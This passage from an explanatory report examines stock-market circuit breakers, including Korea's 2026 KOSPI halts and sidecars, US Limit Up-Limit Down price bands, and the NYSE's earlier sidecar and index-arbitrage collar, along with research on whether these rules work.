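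The rule applies separately to KOSPI, which lists large companies, and KOSDAQ, which lists smaller ones. The halt of 6 November appears to have been the eleventh of the year for KOSPI alone. Yoon (2026) gives that figure in *US "AI Shock" Devastates Korean Stocks*, and earlier reports support it. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) called it the exchange's tenth, a count that has been widely repeated. News Tomato's *Circuit Breaker Triggered as KOSPI Plunges 8%* (2026) called the halt of 28 July the eighth. The next day, The Korea Times' English-language report *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) called another halt the eighth as well, and the English count seems to have been one short ever since.

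KOSDAQ also halted on 28 and 29 July (Edaily, *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Halted Together Two Days Running*, 2026) and on 15 October (Lee, *Tens of Millions of Won Gone in a Day*, 2026). Adding these halts brings the total for both markets to at least 14 by 6 November.

Price movements after the halts varied. The table covers five of the KOSPI halts, with closing figures from Edaily's *KOSPI Trading Halted After 8% Plunge* (2026) and *Sixth Circuit Breaker This Year* (2026), Kim Bo-ra's *KOSPI Gives Back Its Gains in a Day* (2026), and Financial News's *The Stock Market Plunge in Numbers* (2026).

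| Date | KOSPI at the close | Compared with the 8 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 9.99 percent down | Lower |
| 26 June | Between 5 and 6 percent down | Higher |
| 7 July | 4.91 percent down | Higher |
| 15 October | 7.57 percent down | Higher |
| 6 November | 6.02 percent down | Higher |

The market recovered after four of the five halts, but of the four American halts, only the one on 18 March ended with the market above the threshold. Together that makes five recoveries out of nine, about what tossing a coin would give.

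The halt of 6 November shows that recovery can be slow. KOSPI opened 2.24 percent down, and the exchange stopped trading three minutes and 33 seconds later. Almost as soon as continuous trading resumed, at about 9:34 a.m., the exchange had to impose its separate five-minute stop on program trading. At 9:48 the index was still 7.8 percent down. It recovered part of the loss over the rest of the day, as Korean institutions and individuals bought what foreign investors were selling. Those buyers may have decided to buy during the half-hour halt, but they also had the next six hours to decide.

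The halts did not stop the longer decline. KOSPI closed at 8,204 on 23 June and 5,060 on 6 November, and by 23 November it had dropped to 4,211, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Buyers also seem to have become less eager. Earlier Korean halts often preceded a strong rebound on the next trading day, but Edaily's *Seven Circuit Breakers This Year* (2026) reported in July that this pattern had weakened. The rule was not designed to hold up share prices for months, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the rule.

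The frequency of the halts is a better reason for criticism. Moon (2026), in *"A 4% Fall Is Nothing"*, counts 15 KOSPI halts up to 29 July, nine of them in 2026. The S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962. KOSPI swings more partly because two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, made up 57 percent of its value at their peak in June. At that weight, a 14 percent fall in those two companies would take the index down 8 percent and stop trading in every other company's shares. Chen recommends wider thresholds for markets that normally swing more, and by that standard 8 percent was too tight for Korea in 2026.

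### Does the threshold itself pull prices down?

Market-wide halts are too rare to show whether they calm a panic, so researchers study days when the market came near a threshold without necessarily reaching it. Chen and colleagues used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the price was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. Volatility rose most steeply close to the threshold.

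Kim applied a similar method to minute-by-minute data on Korean index futures from August 2015 to May 2025. On both KOSPI and KOSDAQ futures, the chance that the price would fall in the next minute rose as the threshold approached. The effects were stronger on KOSDAQ, where liquidity is thinner. Average returns also rose near the threshold, even though a fall became more likely. This fits the model, because if fear of a halt pushes the price below what the shares are worth, buyers earn more on average in exchange for the risk of being unable to sell during a halt.

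These findings match the theory, but they share a weakness. A market that is down 6 percent is close to the threshold, but prices also swing more on days with such steep losses, with or without a circuit breaker. Kim controls for recent price declines and for market conditions such as the gap between buying and selling prices, which helps but can't remove the problem entirely.

The late-afternoon exception offers a cleaner test of whether fear of a halt drives the selling. At 2:50 p.m. in Seoul, the next threshold jumps from 8 percent to 20 percent while the news stays the same. If that fear is the cause, selling pressure should ease then. Kim excluded those minutes so the rule change would not distort the results.

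A review by Sifat and Mohamad (2020), which Kim cites, found that 21 of 33 studies from 1997 to 2019 supported the magnet effect. The count includes studies of other kinds of price-based halt, so it is weaker evidence about market-wide circuit breakers than the ratio suggests. The effect is probably real, but its size seems to depend heavily on how the rule is designed.

### What differed between the cases

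| Case | First halt | Next threshold | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5 percent, 30 minutes | About 7 percent, which ended the day | Reached it in 24 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 5 percent, 15 minutes | 7 percent, which ended the day | Reached it in about 7 minutes, then about 2 |
| US, March 2020 | 7 percent, 15 minutes | 13 percent, another 15 minutes | Never reached it |
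| Korea, five halts of 2026 | 8 percent, 20 minutes and a 10-minute auction | 15 percent, another 20 minutes | Closed well short of it |

In the first two cases, the next threshold was less than three percentage points away, and reaching it meant being locked in until the next day. In the other two, it was six or seven points away and meant a short wait. Prices moved quickly to the second threshold only in the first two cases. The magnet theory predicts this, but the four cases come from three countries and differ in many other ways, including how experienced the investors were. Designers could apply the lesson fairly easily by leaving a wide gap after the first halt and not making the next one much worse.

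The length of the halt seems to matter less than what happens during it. Korea's 30-minute stoppage did not produce clearly better results than the 15-minute American one, and in 1997 traders had nothing to do during a full 30-minute halt. An auction lets buyers and sellers meet at one price, but it can't make people buy if they think the price is still too high. On 23 June KOSPI stopped at 2:33 p.m. and went through the full auction, then fell further in the last half hour of trading. By then, under the late-afternoon exception, only a 20 percent fall could trigger another halt, so a rush to beat the next halt can't explain the further decline.

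This suggests that the most important difference lies outside the rule, in what started the fall. In China, in March 2020 and on most of the Korean days, the fall began with news: a weakening economy, a pandemic, strikes between the United States and Iran, or an American election that raised fears for the building of AI data centres. Program selling may have added to these falls, but nobody has shown that a feedback loop among trading programs caused them. A pause does not change the news. It can interrupt a loop, but only if people use the time to change the orders or programs that would otherwise resume selling when the market reopens.

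October 1987 was different because prices arrived late, orders went unanswered and nobody knew which firms were solvent. A halt can help in those conditions. An index threshold can't distinguish such a day from one when shares fall quickly for good reason, so Chen recommends that regulators also look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Regulators would then have to define disorder in advance or leave officials to judge it within minutes while prices are falling.

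## Can price bands contain a crash while trading goes on?

Unlike a market-wide halt, a price band lets a stock keep trading as long as buyers and sellers agree on a price inside the band. The bands that US exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash are good at blocking absurd prices, such as the one cent at which Accenture shares traded during that crash. They do much less to limit a fall spread over ten minutes, and on 24 August 2015 the trading pauses that back them up added to the confusion.

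### The breakers that came before

From 2006, if a trade would have moved a stock's price too far, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped matching orders for that stock automatically and looked for more buyers or sellers by hand. The SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) point out in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that other exchanges kept trading the stock, so its price could differ between exchanges.

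After the Flash Crash, the exchanges and FINRA introduced single-stock circuit breakers that applied on all trading venues. They covered S&P 500 companies from June 2010 and nearly all stocks a year later. If a stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, its listing exchange paused trading in it for at least five minutes.

This rule reacted to completed trades, so at least one bad trade had to happen before the pause. Worse, one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy stock, for example if someone accidentally sold a few shares of a $100 stock for $85. Brogaard and Roshak (2016), whose work Moise and Flaherty review, found that these breakers reduced extreme price moves but made prices less accurate.

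### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

The SEC approved Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) in May 2012, and it began operating in April 2013. It prevents trades outside its price band, except a few specialized kinds listed in FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*.

The band surrounds a reference price, the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. Two data processors calculate this average continuously, but they update the reference price only if the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent and it has been in force for 30 seconds. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current band widths, which apply on each side of the reference price.

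| Previous closing price | Large companies and actively traded funds | Other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less |

Large companies here are those in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, a broader index. The bands double in width during the last 25 minutes of the trading day, except for "other" stocks priced above $3.

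Suppose a large company's shares have traded at $100 for some time, so the band runs from $95 to $105. Someone places a big sell order with no minimum price, and too few buyers are offering $95 or more to fill it. Cboe, an exchange operator, explains what happens next in its *Limit Up/Down FAQ*.

1. The exchange fills as much of the order as it can at $95 or more. If the order is valid all day, the remainder waits as an offer to sell at $95.
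2. The lowest offer in the market now equals the floor of the band, so the stock enters a "limit state". For up to 15 seconds, trades can still take place at $95 and the reference price stays fixed. If buyers take all the shares on offer there, or the seller cancels, normal trading continues.
3. Otherwise the home exchange declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every exchange.
4. During the pause, the home exchange collects orders for an auction. The auction can reopen the stock at a price as low as $90.25, which is 5 percent below the floor.
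5. If there are still too few buyers at that price, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the limit by the same amount again, to $85.50. It can keep extending the pause and lowering the limit in this way.
6. The auction price becomes the new reference price.

The 15 seconds are meant to separate a brief shortage of buyers from a real change in the stock's value. In 2025 stocks and funds entered a limit state 97,195 times, and 11 percent of those episodes led to trading pauses, or about 43 pauses a day. The Operating Committee, made up of the exchanges and FINRA, sees no need to change the width of the price bands. Its report counts events and compares them with the previous year, but doesn't test whether the pauses led to better prices, so it is weak evidence that the widths are right.

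Price bands can also block trading on one side only. If the best bid drops below the floor while the lowest offer stays inside the band, nobody can sell immediately, but no limit state begins. The home exchange may pause the stock but doesn't have to. Most of these episodes end within seconds, but in less than four months of 2014, more than 4,000 in smaller stocks lasted over half an hour, according to Moise and Flaherty.

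### Falls that stay inside the band

Because the reference price is a moving average, the band follows the price down. If a stock falls steadily and its trades are evenly spaced, its five-minute average equals its price two and a half minutes earlier. A stock losing 1 percent a minute therefore trades about 2.5 percent below its average, which is inside a 5 percent band. It would have to lose about 2.1 percent a minute to reach the bottom of the band.

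The updating rule lowers that figure a little. The reference price can be up to 1 percent out of date, and in a falling market that makes both it and the floor too high, so the stock reaches the floor sooner. Just before an update, a fall of about 1.7 percent a minute is enough.

The table applies both rules to the $100 stock, starting from a period of flat prices.

| Speed of the fall | Result |
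|---|---|
| $5 a minute | Reaches a floor of $95 after one minute |
| $2 a minute | Reaches a floor of $94.05 after about three minutes |
| $1 a minute | Trades at $90 after ten minutes, with the floor at $88.55 |

If the last stock kept losing a dollar a minute, it would reach the floor only after about 41 minutes, at a price of about $59. A dollar would then be about 1.7 percent of its price.

In a real crash, trading usually speeds up as the price falls, so the average contains more of the latest, lowest prices than it would if trades were evenly spaced. The floor therefore drops faster than in the table, which makes a pause even less likely. In the Flash Crash, the broad market fell by an average of little more than 1 percent a minute, and a steady fall at that speed would have stayed inside a 5 percent band. The same band would have kept Accenture from trading anywhere near a cent.

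The gap is partly deliberate. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes a balance between bands so wide that people trade at prices far from what a stock is worth and bands so narrow that pauses keep the price from adjusting to news. A band that moves with recent prices favours adjustment, so it allows a slow decline whether the decline is justified or caused by panic.

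### More pauses where trading is thin

Moise and Flaherty compared how often trading paused under the single-stock circuit breakers, in the winter of 2012–13, with how often it paused under LULD. Pauses in large stocks and actively traded funds fell from 0.44 a day to 0.16 in the summer of 2013 and 0.21 in the summer of 2014. Pauses in all other stocks and funds rose from 0.49 a day to 29.19.

The economists suggest two reasons for the increase. The new bands were narrower than the old triggers, especially for smaller stocks, and many smaller stocks began the day with a bad reference price. When a stock had no trade at the opening, the rule used the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Suppose a stock closed at $20 and the next morning had a bid at $10 and an offer at $40. The midpoint would be $25, and the 20 percent band then used at the opening would put the floor at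 $20. An ordinary offer at the previous day's closing price could therefore set off a pause.

Some false halts, or pauses caused by ordinary activity, came from a scheduled change in the width of the price bands. The bands were originally twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, and when they narrowed at 9:45 a.m., some quotes were suddenly outside them. In the summer of 2014, 36 percent of the pauses in smaller stocks occurred between 9:45 and 9:50, just over 1 percent of the trading day.

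The study also found that 87 percent of the 2014 pauses in large stocks were followed by a price reversal. This suggests that buyers had only been missing briefly, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The study counted a price as reversed if, one minute after trading resumed, it was within 5 percent of the last price before the pause, so a price that hadn't moved would qualify. The figure also covers only about 16 pauses, based on a rate of 0.21 a day.

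Findings differ on whether LULD reduced cancelled trades. Moise and Flaherty used cancellations as a rough measure of trades at clearly wrong prices and found no reduction compared with the earlier breakers. The exchanges counted only cases with at least six cancellations in one stock on one day, and found fewer of these under LULD. Their measure suits the purpose of the rule better, because clusters of cancellations are closer to what happened in the Flash Crash, but they were assessing their own system. A separate SEC study found that LULD reduced extreme temporary price swings compared with the earlier breakers, although the result depended on the method.

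Large stocks probably gained from the change. For smaller stocks, the study mostly measured the early rule's faults. The SEC noted that the study covers a period before the exchanges corrected the opening reference price. Smaller stocks still account for most pauses, however. In 2025, ordinary stocks priced above $3 and outside the two large-company indexes accounted for about 65 percent of pauses, though they made up only 41 percent of the stocks and funds covered.

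### The morning of 24 August 2015

The early rule's hardest test came on a Monday when prices were already falling before the market opened. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, started regular trading 5.2 percent below Friday's close. It was down 7.8 percent by 9:35 a.m. and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40. These figures come from an SEC staff research note, summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

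LULD paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, an average of more than three each. Four out of five of all exchange-traded products had no pauses.

Arbitrage keeps the price of a fund like SPY close to the value of the shares it holds, but only if traders have reliable share prices. Many were missing that morning because the NYSE, which opened stocks partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. Orders waiting in the funds' order books were more than 90 percent below normal in the opening minutes. The late openings can't fully explain the funds' price swings, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly even though every Nasdaq stock opened on time.

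In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined 926 funds, 231 of which had trading pauses. They ranked the funds by each of several characteristics and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter.

- Funds with the biggest surge in trading volume were 7 times as likely to pause.
- Funds that lost the largest share of their waiting orders were 5 times as likely.
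- Funds whose prices usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely.

The last group was an obvious target for anyone who wanted to sell American shares quickly. These funds therefore faced heavy selling while buyers were absent, and the pauses responded to a real disruption. Most of the pauses can't have been false halts caused by the bands narrowing at 9:45, since 180 of the 231 funds first paused before then.

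Six of the 41 biggest companies fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after they opened, but LULD paused only one of them. The wide opening bands help explain this. A stock that closed at $100 and opened at $88 had its first floor at $79.20, almost 21 percent below its close.

The market-wide circuit breaker didn't help either. The official S&P 500 index still used Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that hadn't opened, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2 percent. That was short of the 7 percent needed to halt trading, although SPY had lost 7.8 percent.

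### When reopening became the problem

ICI, the fund industry's trade body, concluded that LULD had halted trading properly but that reopening was "quite a different story". Its members had reason to blame exchange rules rather than the design of their funds, but the details support ICI's conclusion. Each exchange had its own reopening procedure. If the home exchange had not reopened a stock within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it, and the reference price went back to the one used before the pause.

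Suppose a fund had a reference price of $100 and paused at a floor of $90, and investors then decided it was worth $88. If the auction failed and other exchanges resumed trading after ten minutes, the reference price was again $100 and the floor still $90. Nobody would pay $90, so the fund soon entered another limit state and another pause. Markets Media describes the opposite fault, "leaky bands", in which trading restarted before the processors had published any new band, so nothing blocked an absurd price until they did.

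The exchanges and the SEC have since changed the rule several times. In April 2016 the SEC replaced the midpoint with the previous closing price for stocks that have no opening trade (SEC, 2016). Pauses then dropped significantly, according to data from the exchanges, and an SEC economist confirmed the finding.

Since November 2017, exchanges have had to wait to resume trading until the home exchange has held its auction and the processors have published new bands. If the home exchange has a technical failure, other exchanges may resume trading after at least ten minutes, once they have a band. The steadily widening auction limits in the $100 example date from the same reform. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* presents the longer pauses as a way to wait until buy and sell orders balance. The new procedure makes sense because it removes both the old reference price and the period without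 a band. But when the SEC made LULD permanent in April 2019, the exchanges had not yet published an analysis of the effects, and the procedure had not been tested on a morning like 24 August.

Starting in February 2020, the 2019 order also ended the doubling of the bands at the opening. This removed the false halts at 9:45 but applied narrower bands to the most volatile minutes of the day. Using past data, the exchanges calculated that the number of stocks hitting a limit state in those minutes could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, though they expected traders to adjust their quotes. In 2025, 17 percent of all pauses still occurred in the first 15 minutes, which make up less than 4 percent of the trading day.

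The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024) rejected a later proposal from the exchanges. The agency approved the next big change in August 2026, for the start of overnight trading on the exchanges. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) gives the starting time as 9 p.m. on 6 December. Overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up only 0.8 percent of the total in the second quarter.

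The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets an overnight rule quite different from the daytime one. The band stays fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and the hours just before and after the regular session still have no band. It extends from 20 percent below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., to 20 percent above the higher. A stock that closed at $100 and traded at $104 that evening can move between $80 and $124.80. Because the band is fixed, a slow decline in the price doesn't lower the floor. There is no automatic pause, but the home exchange can halt a stock for the rest of the night. Trading then resumes in a later session, when there are likely to be more buyers. This avoids an auction in a nearly empty market but leaves owners unable to sell for hours.

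### Other ways to handle a price at the limit

Hong Kong's Volatility Control Mechanism lets a stock keep trading within a price band. For large companies, it compares the price of each potential trade with that of the last trade made five minutes earlier. If the two differ by more than 10 percent, a five-minute cooling-off period begins, during which the stock can trade only within 10 percent of the earlier price. Normal trading then resumes without an auction.

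If the $100 stock fell by $2 a minute, it would reach Hong Kong's limit of $90 after five minutes and the LULD floor of $94.05 after about three. Hong Kong's band is twice as wide, but its reference price is also about twice as old, so both rules respond only to falls of roughly 2 percent a minute or more, and neither would stop the stock that loses a dollar a minute.

Keeping the stock open avoids the reopening problems of 24 August. An owner who urgently needs cash can still sell at $90 if a buyer is willing. But if everyone thinks the stock is worth $85, no one will buy at $90, and trading will stop even though the stock is officially open. Without an auction, investors also learn little about where the price will settle when the five minutes end.

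Many European exchanges use volatility interruptions, which switch a stock from continuous trading to an auction lasting a few minutes. An interruption begins if the next trade would fall outside a range around the last price, or outside a second, wider range around the price set in the last auction. The second range eventually catches a slow fall that LULD can miss, because the auction price doesn't change with each trade.

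The older European evidence on price limits is discouraging. In the studies that Moise and Flaherty review, limits on the Athens exchange delayed price changes without reducing volatility, and limits in Spain were followed by higher volatility. Those limits kept a stock's price within a fixed range for the whole day. A volatility interruption lets the auction set a price outside the range, so these findings are stronger evidence against rigid bands, such as the new American overnight bands, than against interruptions.

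American studies of pauses that end in an auction or a similar reopening are a closer match. Corwin and Lipson (2000) found that traders used such pauses to cancel old orders and submit new ones that reflected current conditions, which is what an auction needs. Christie and colleagues (2002) compared Nasdaq stocks that reopened after five minutes with stocks that stayed closed overnight and resumed trading after another 90 minutes in the morning. Trading was calmer and cheaper after the longer halts. Few shareholders would accept waiting overnight after every sharp fall, but the result supports extending a pause until the auction produces a price, as American exchanges have done since 2017.

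## What happened when only program trading was stopped?

Halts and price bands apply to everyone in a market. Some exchanges have also restricted program trading alone while other investors carried on, which is the closest markets have come to slowing machines without stopping people. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had two such rules, and South Korea still uses one. The NYSE's longer-lived rule stopped most of the trading it targeted, but share prices still followed futures prices, though more slowly. Korea's rule now takes effect so often that some commentators want to abolish it.

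### The New York sidecar

The NYSE introduced its sidecar in 1988, in response to the crash of October 1987, to keep a sudden fall in futures from reaching shares through program trades. The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (1999) describes how it worked.

1. S&P 500 futures fall 12 points below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m.
2. For the next five minutes, the exchange's computers divert program traders' market orders for S&P 500 stocks into a separate file for each stock. Other orders trade as usual.
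3. The system pairs the buy orders in each file with the sell orders.
4. After five minutes, the system reports any surplus to the stock's specialist, the market maker responsible for trading in that stock.
5. The program orders can then trade. If too few people want to take the other side, trading in that stock halts for everyone.

Suppose programs send orders to sell 50,000 shares of a company and to buy 20,000. The specialist learns that sell orders exceed buy orders by 30,000 shares, and can look for buyers for all 30,000 instead of meeting the orders one by one. For the rest of the day, the rule also banned certain stop orders, except those of up to 2,099 shares from individual investors.

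The NYSE ended the sidecar in February 1999. It told the SEC that program traders had sent few orders while a sidecar was in force, and that its other restrictions made the sidecar unnecessary. SEC staff had also found that the sidecar had no discernible effect on the decline of 27 October 1997, when the market went on to hit both halt thresholds. In *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026), Lee Yeon-woo instead attributes the decision to an SEC finding that halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading settles on a price. The SEC's order doesn't give that reason for ending the sidecar, although it includes a similar concern about the exchange's other curb.

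Traders who knew that their program orders would wait five minutes had little reason to send them, so the file may have been almost empty because the rule kept programs away. But those traders could come back five minutes later, and the experience of October 1997 suggests that the delay didn't change where prices went.

The threshold had also become far too sensitive. Twelve points was more than 4 percent of the S&P 500 in late 1988 but only about 1 percent in early 1999, so an ordinary morning decline could trigger a rule meant for crashes.

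### The collar on index arbitrage

In the summer of 1990 the NYSE added a second curb, called the collar, to the same rule, Rule 80A. The collar covered only index arbitrage, but it could last all day. It took effect once the Dow moved 50 points from the previous close, and ended early if the Dow returned to within 25 points of that close.

After the Dow fell 50 points, an index arbitrage program could sell an S&P 500 stock only at a price above the last different price. Suppose a stock trades at $50 and then at $49.75. The program can't sell at $49.75, because the price has just fallen. If another investor then pays $50, the program can sell at $50 too, and can keep selling at that price until the price drops again. This lets the program sell after the price rises, but its sales can't push the price down. After the Dow rose 50 points, a program could buy only at a price below the last different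 price.

The collar's threshold, like the sidecar's, was a fixed number of points, so it became a smaller percentage move as the market rose. The Dow set off the collar 68 times between August 1990 and December 1993, and 366 times in 1998. That was more than once per trading day, since the collar could end and start again within a day. The SEC calculated that a 2 percent threshold would have reduced the 1998 figure to 42, and the exchange adopted that threshold in 1999. It abolished the collar in November 2007.

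### Less arbitrage, but a similar market

Overdahl and McMillan (1997), in *Another Day, Another Collar*, used the exchange's records of which trades were index arbitrage. They studied 39 occasions when the collar took effect in the middle of the trading day. They compared these with 27 days between October 1986 and July 1990 when the Dow moved 50 points and no collar existed. They left out 1988, when the exchange had an earlier curb on its electronic order system.

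The table shows the average value of arbitrage in the 90 minutes before and after the Dow moved 50 points. It includes only the trades that the collar restricted, which were sales on falling days and purchases on rising days.

| Kind of day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, no collar | $100 million | $130 million |
| Falling, with collar | $124 million | $45 million |
| Rising, no collar | $133 million | $127 million |
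| Rising, with collar | $162 million | $44 million |

If arbitrage on the falling days had grown by 30 percent, as it did without a collar, it would have reached about $161 million. It reached 28 percent of that, and the percentage was the same on rising days. Arbitrage that member firms did for customers fell from $25 million to $2 million on falling days.

Kuserk, Locke and Sayers (1992) had earlier tried to infer the amount of arbitrage from the gaps between futures and share prices, and concluded that the collar was not constraining it unduly. The direct records showed that the rule had cut the trading it restricted by more than two-thirds, which price data had not revealed because prices changed so little.

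Overdahl and McMillan then estimated that movements in share prices closed 13.1 percent of a gap with futures prices each minute before the collar took effect and 7.3 percent afterwards. On the comparison days, the rate barely changed, from 10.9 to 10.4 percent. If nothing else moved prices, half of a gap would close in about five minutes at the rate before the collar and about nine minutes at the rate afterwards.

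The two markets stayed linked because arbitrage was only one of the connections between them. Under the collar, a market maker who saw futures fall could still lower the price offered for shares without waiting for an arbitrage order, and an investor who wanted to sell a whole portfolio could still choose whichever market paid more.

Trading costs hardly changed either. On days when prices fell, the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 0.04 percent of the share price with the collar and by 0.05 percent without it, although data for about half of the collar days were missing.

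Share prices moved less from minute to minute. Compared with days without a collar, volatility dropped by about half on falling days and by nearly a fifth on rising days. But part of this drop came from the way volatility is measured. Suppose news in the futures market means that shares should fall by 1 percent. If they fall the whole 1 percent in the first minute and then stay flat for four minutes, the standard deviation of the five one-minute changes is 0.4 percentage points. If they fall 0.2 percentage points in each minute, it is zero. Shareholders lose the same amount in both cases. Overdahl and McMillan found a shift towards the second pattern, with each minute's movement more likely to continue in the next. Within half an hour of the trigger, the average path of share prices did not differ significantly from that on comparison days.

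Two later studies appear to disagree about whether the collar separated the futures and share markets. Ergun (2009), in *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*, tested whether recent movements in one market predicted movements in the other, after allowing for the usual daily pattern of volatility, and found that the collar did not separate them. Goldstein (2015), in *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, found a small but statistically significant fall in share-price volatility and concluded that the collar did separate the markets to a limited extent.

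A slower link between futures and share prices would explain both results. If half of a gap between them takes nine minutes to close instead of five, futures still predict share prices, as Ergun found. Each adjustment is also spread over more minutes, so measured volatility falls a little, as Goldstein found. On this reading, the collar turned some sharp drops into slower drops of similar size. The few extra minutes could help someone find out what has happened, but they don't protect anyone from the loss.

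The disagreement about market direction is harder to resolve. Goldstein found a stronger calming effect in rising markets, while Overdahl and McMillan found a stronger one in falling markets. The older result is not very secure because it rests on only 39 events, split between rising and falling markets, and its comparison days come from an earlier period. If Goldstein is right, the collar helped less in falling markets, even though a market fall had prompted it. Ergun also found that volatility passed in both directions between futures and shares, which is a problem for any rule that assumes it passes only from futures to shares.

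### How Korea's sidecar works

South Korea's exchange introduced a sidecar for its main market, KOSPI, in November 1996 and for KOSDAQ in March 2001. A sell-side sidecar holds back program selling after a sharp fall, and a buy-side sidecar holds back program buying after a sharp rise. KOSPI's sidecar takes effect when the main index future moves by at least 5 percent and the move lasts for one minute. On KOSDAQ, the future must move by 6 percent and the share index by 3 percent in the same direction, also for one minute.

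For the next five minutes, the exchange holds program orders in the direction of the move. Futures trading and ordinary orders from individual investors continue. The Korea Exchange's published rule for KOSDAQ also bars traders from cancelling or correcting the held orders. After the five minutes, the held orders enter the market in the sequence they arrived.

Korea's five-minute pause differs from New York's sidecar, and from the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, when traders could change or cancel their orders. A Korean fund manager can't withdraw a sell order during the pause, and the rule has no step for matching waiting sellers with buyers before releasing the orders. If programs send orders to sell 30,000 shares of one company during the pause, all 30,000 reach the market together. If there are fewer buyers by then, the price may drop further than if the orders had arrived gradually.

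### More than a hundred sidecars in 2026

The exchange had imposed 43 sidecars on KOSPI by 30 July, compared with 26 in 2008, the year of the global financial crisis, according to Lee Yeon-woo. The count had reached 62 by 25 November, more than the 60 of the previous 24 years combined, according to Edaily's *This Year's Sidecars Exceed 24 Years' Worth* (2026). There were three in 2025. With KOSDAQ included, the exchange imposed its 100th and 101st sidecars of the year within half an hour on 24 November, Hong (2026) reports in *Already the 101st Sidecar*.

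The 2026 figure, which newspapers call a record, is the highest under the current 5 percent threshold, but an older version of the rule triggered sidecars far more often. Park, Eom and Jang (2007), in *The Role and Redesign of the Sidecar in the Korean Stock Market*, count 120 sidecars on the main market in 1997 and 183 in 1998. Their study covers three versions of the rule.

| Period | Move in futures needed | When the sidecar ended | Number |
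|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 to July 1998 | 3 percent for five minutes | When futures came back to within 2 percent, or near the close | 269 |
| July 1998 to May 2001 | 4 percent for one minute | After five minutes | 130 |
| May 2001 to December 2004 | 5 percent for one minute | After five minutes | 16 |

From July 1998 the exchange also allowed only one sidecar a day. Sidecars became rare after the last change, and Digital Today (2026) lists 14 years between 2001 and 2026 with none on the main market. The threshold has not changed since, so the return of frequent sidecars reflects much larger price swings.

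Several times in 2026, prices kept falling after a sell-side sidecar until the exchange halted the whole market. This happened on KOSPI on 28 and 29 July, according to Lee Yeon-woo, and on KOSDAQ on 15 October, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). KOSPI also had a sell-side sidecar and a full halt on both 4 and 9 March.

On 6 November the full halt came before the sidecar, as Edaily's *KOSPI Falls Below 5,000* (2026) reported. This was probably because the sidecar doesn't operate during the first five minutes of trading, a restriction that Park, Eom and Jang describe. KOSPI reached the threshold for a full halt in less than four minutes, when prices were moving fastest and the milder sidecar was still unavailable.

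A full halt after a sidecar doesn't prove that the sidecar failed. Futures will usually fall 5 percent before the index falls 8 percent, so most full halts would follow a sidecar even if sidecars often worked. KOSPI had far more sidecars than full halts in 2026, but that doesn't prove sidecars work, because some of them paused program buying and many of the falls might have ended without intervention. The July and October cases show only that five minutes without program selling can't be relied on to stop a large decline.

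### The dispute over keeping it

Some Korean critics argue that orders pile up during the pause and flood in afterwards, that five minutes won't change investors' minds, and that traders rush to sell before the market reaches the threshold, the magnet effect familiar from market-wide halts. Seo Ji-yong (2026), a business professor at Sangmyung University, argues in *Restoring Trust in the "Emergency Bell"* that investors may tune out an alarm that sounds every other day. An investor quoted by Digital Today in March already felt indifferent to the pauses. In August, *Sidecars Every Day* (2026), by the journalist Park Kyung-bo, called for a debate on abolishing sidecars, citing distorted prices and the spread of AI trading.

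Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee Yeon-woo that some correction was inevitable after the market had overheated. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames the sidecar for failing to hold prices up, but it is a weak reason for keeping the rule, because if shares were overpriced, a pause in program selling would only delay the correction.

The exchange's defence is more relevant. It told Park Kyung-bo, for *"It Rang 68 Times This Year Alone"* (2026), that the sidecar exists to stop shocks from passing between futures and shares. Program trading may well have made such shocks worse. Edaily reported in July that large program sales were being blamed for the year's price swings. But heavy program selling on volatile days could be a response to the swings as well as a cause. Even if it is a cause, delaying the selling by five minutes may not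 reduce it.

The exchange has said it will improve the rule if necessary, but it seems to have published no specific plan by late November. The simplest change would be a higher threshold, and experience with the American collar suggests that this would make the pauses less frequent. It wouldn't show whether the remaining five-minute pauses do any good.

### What earlier Korean sidecars did

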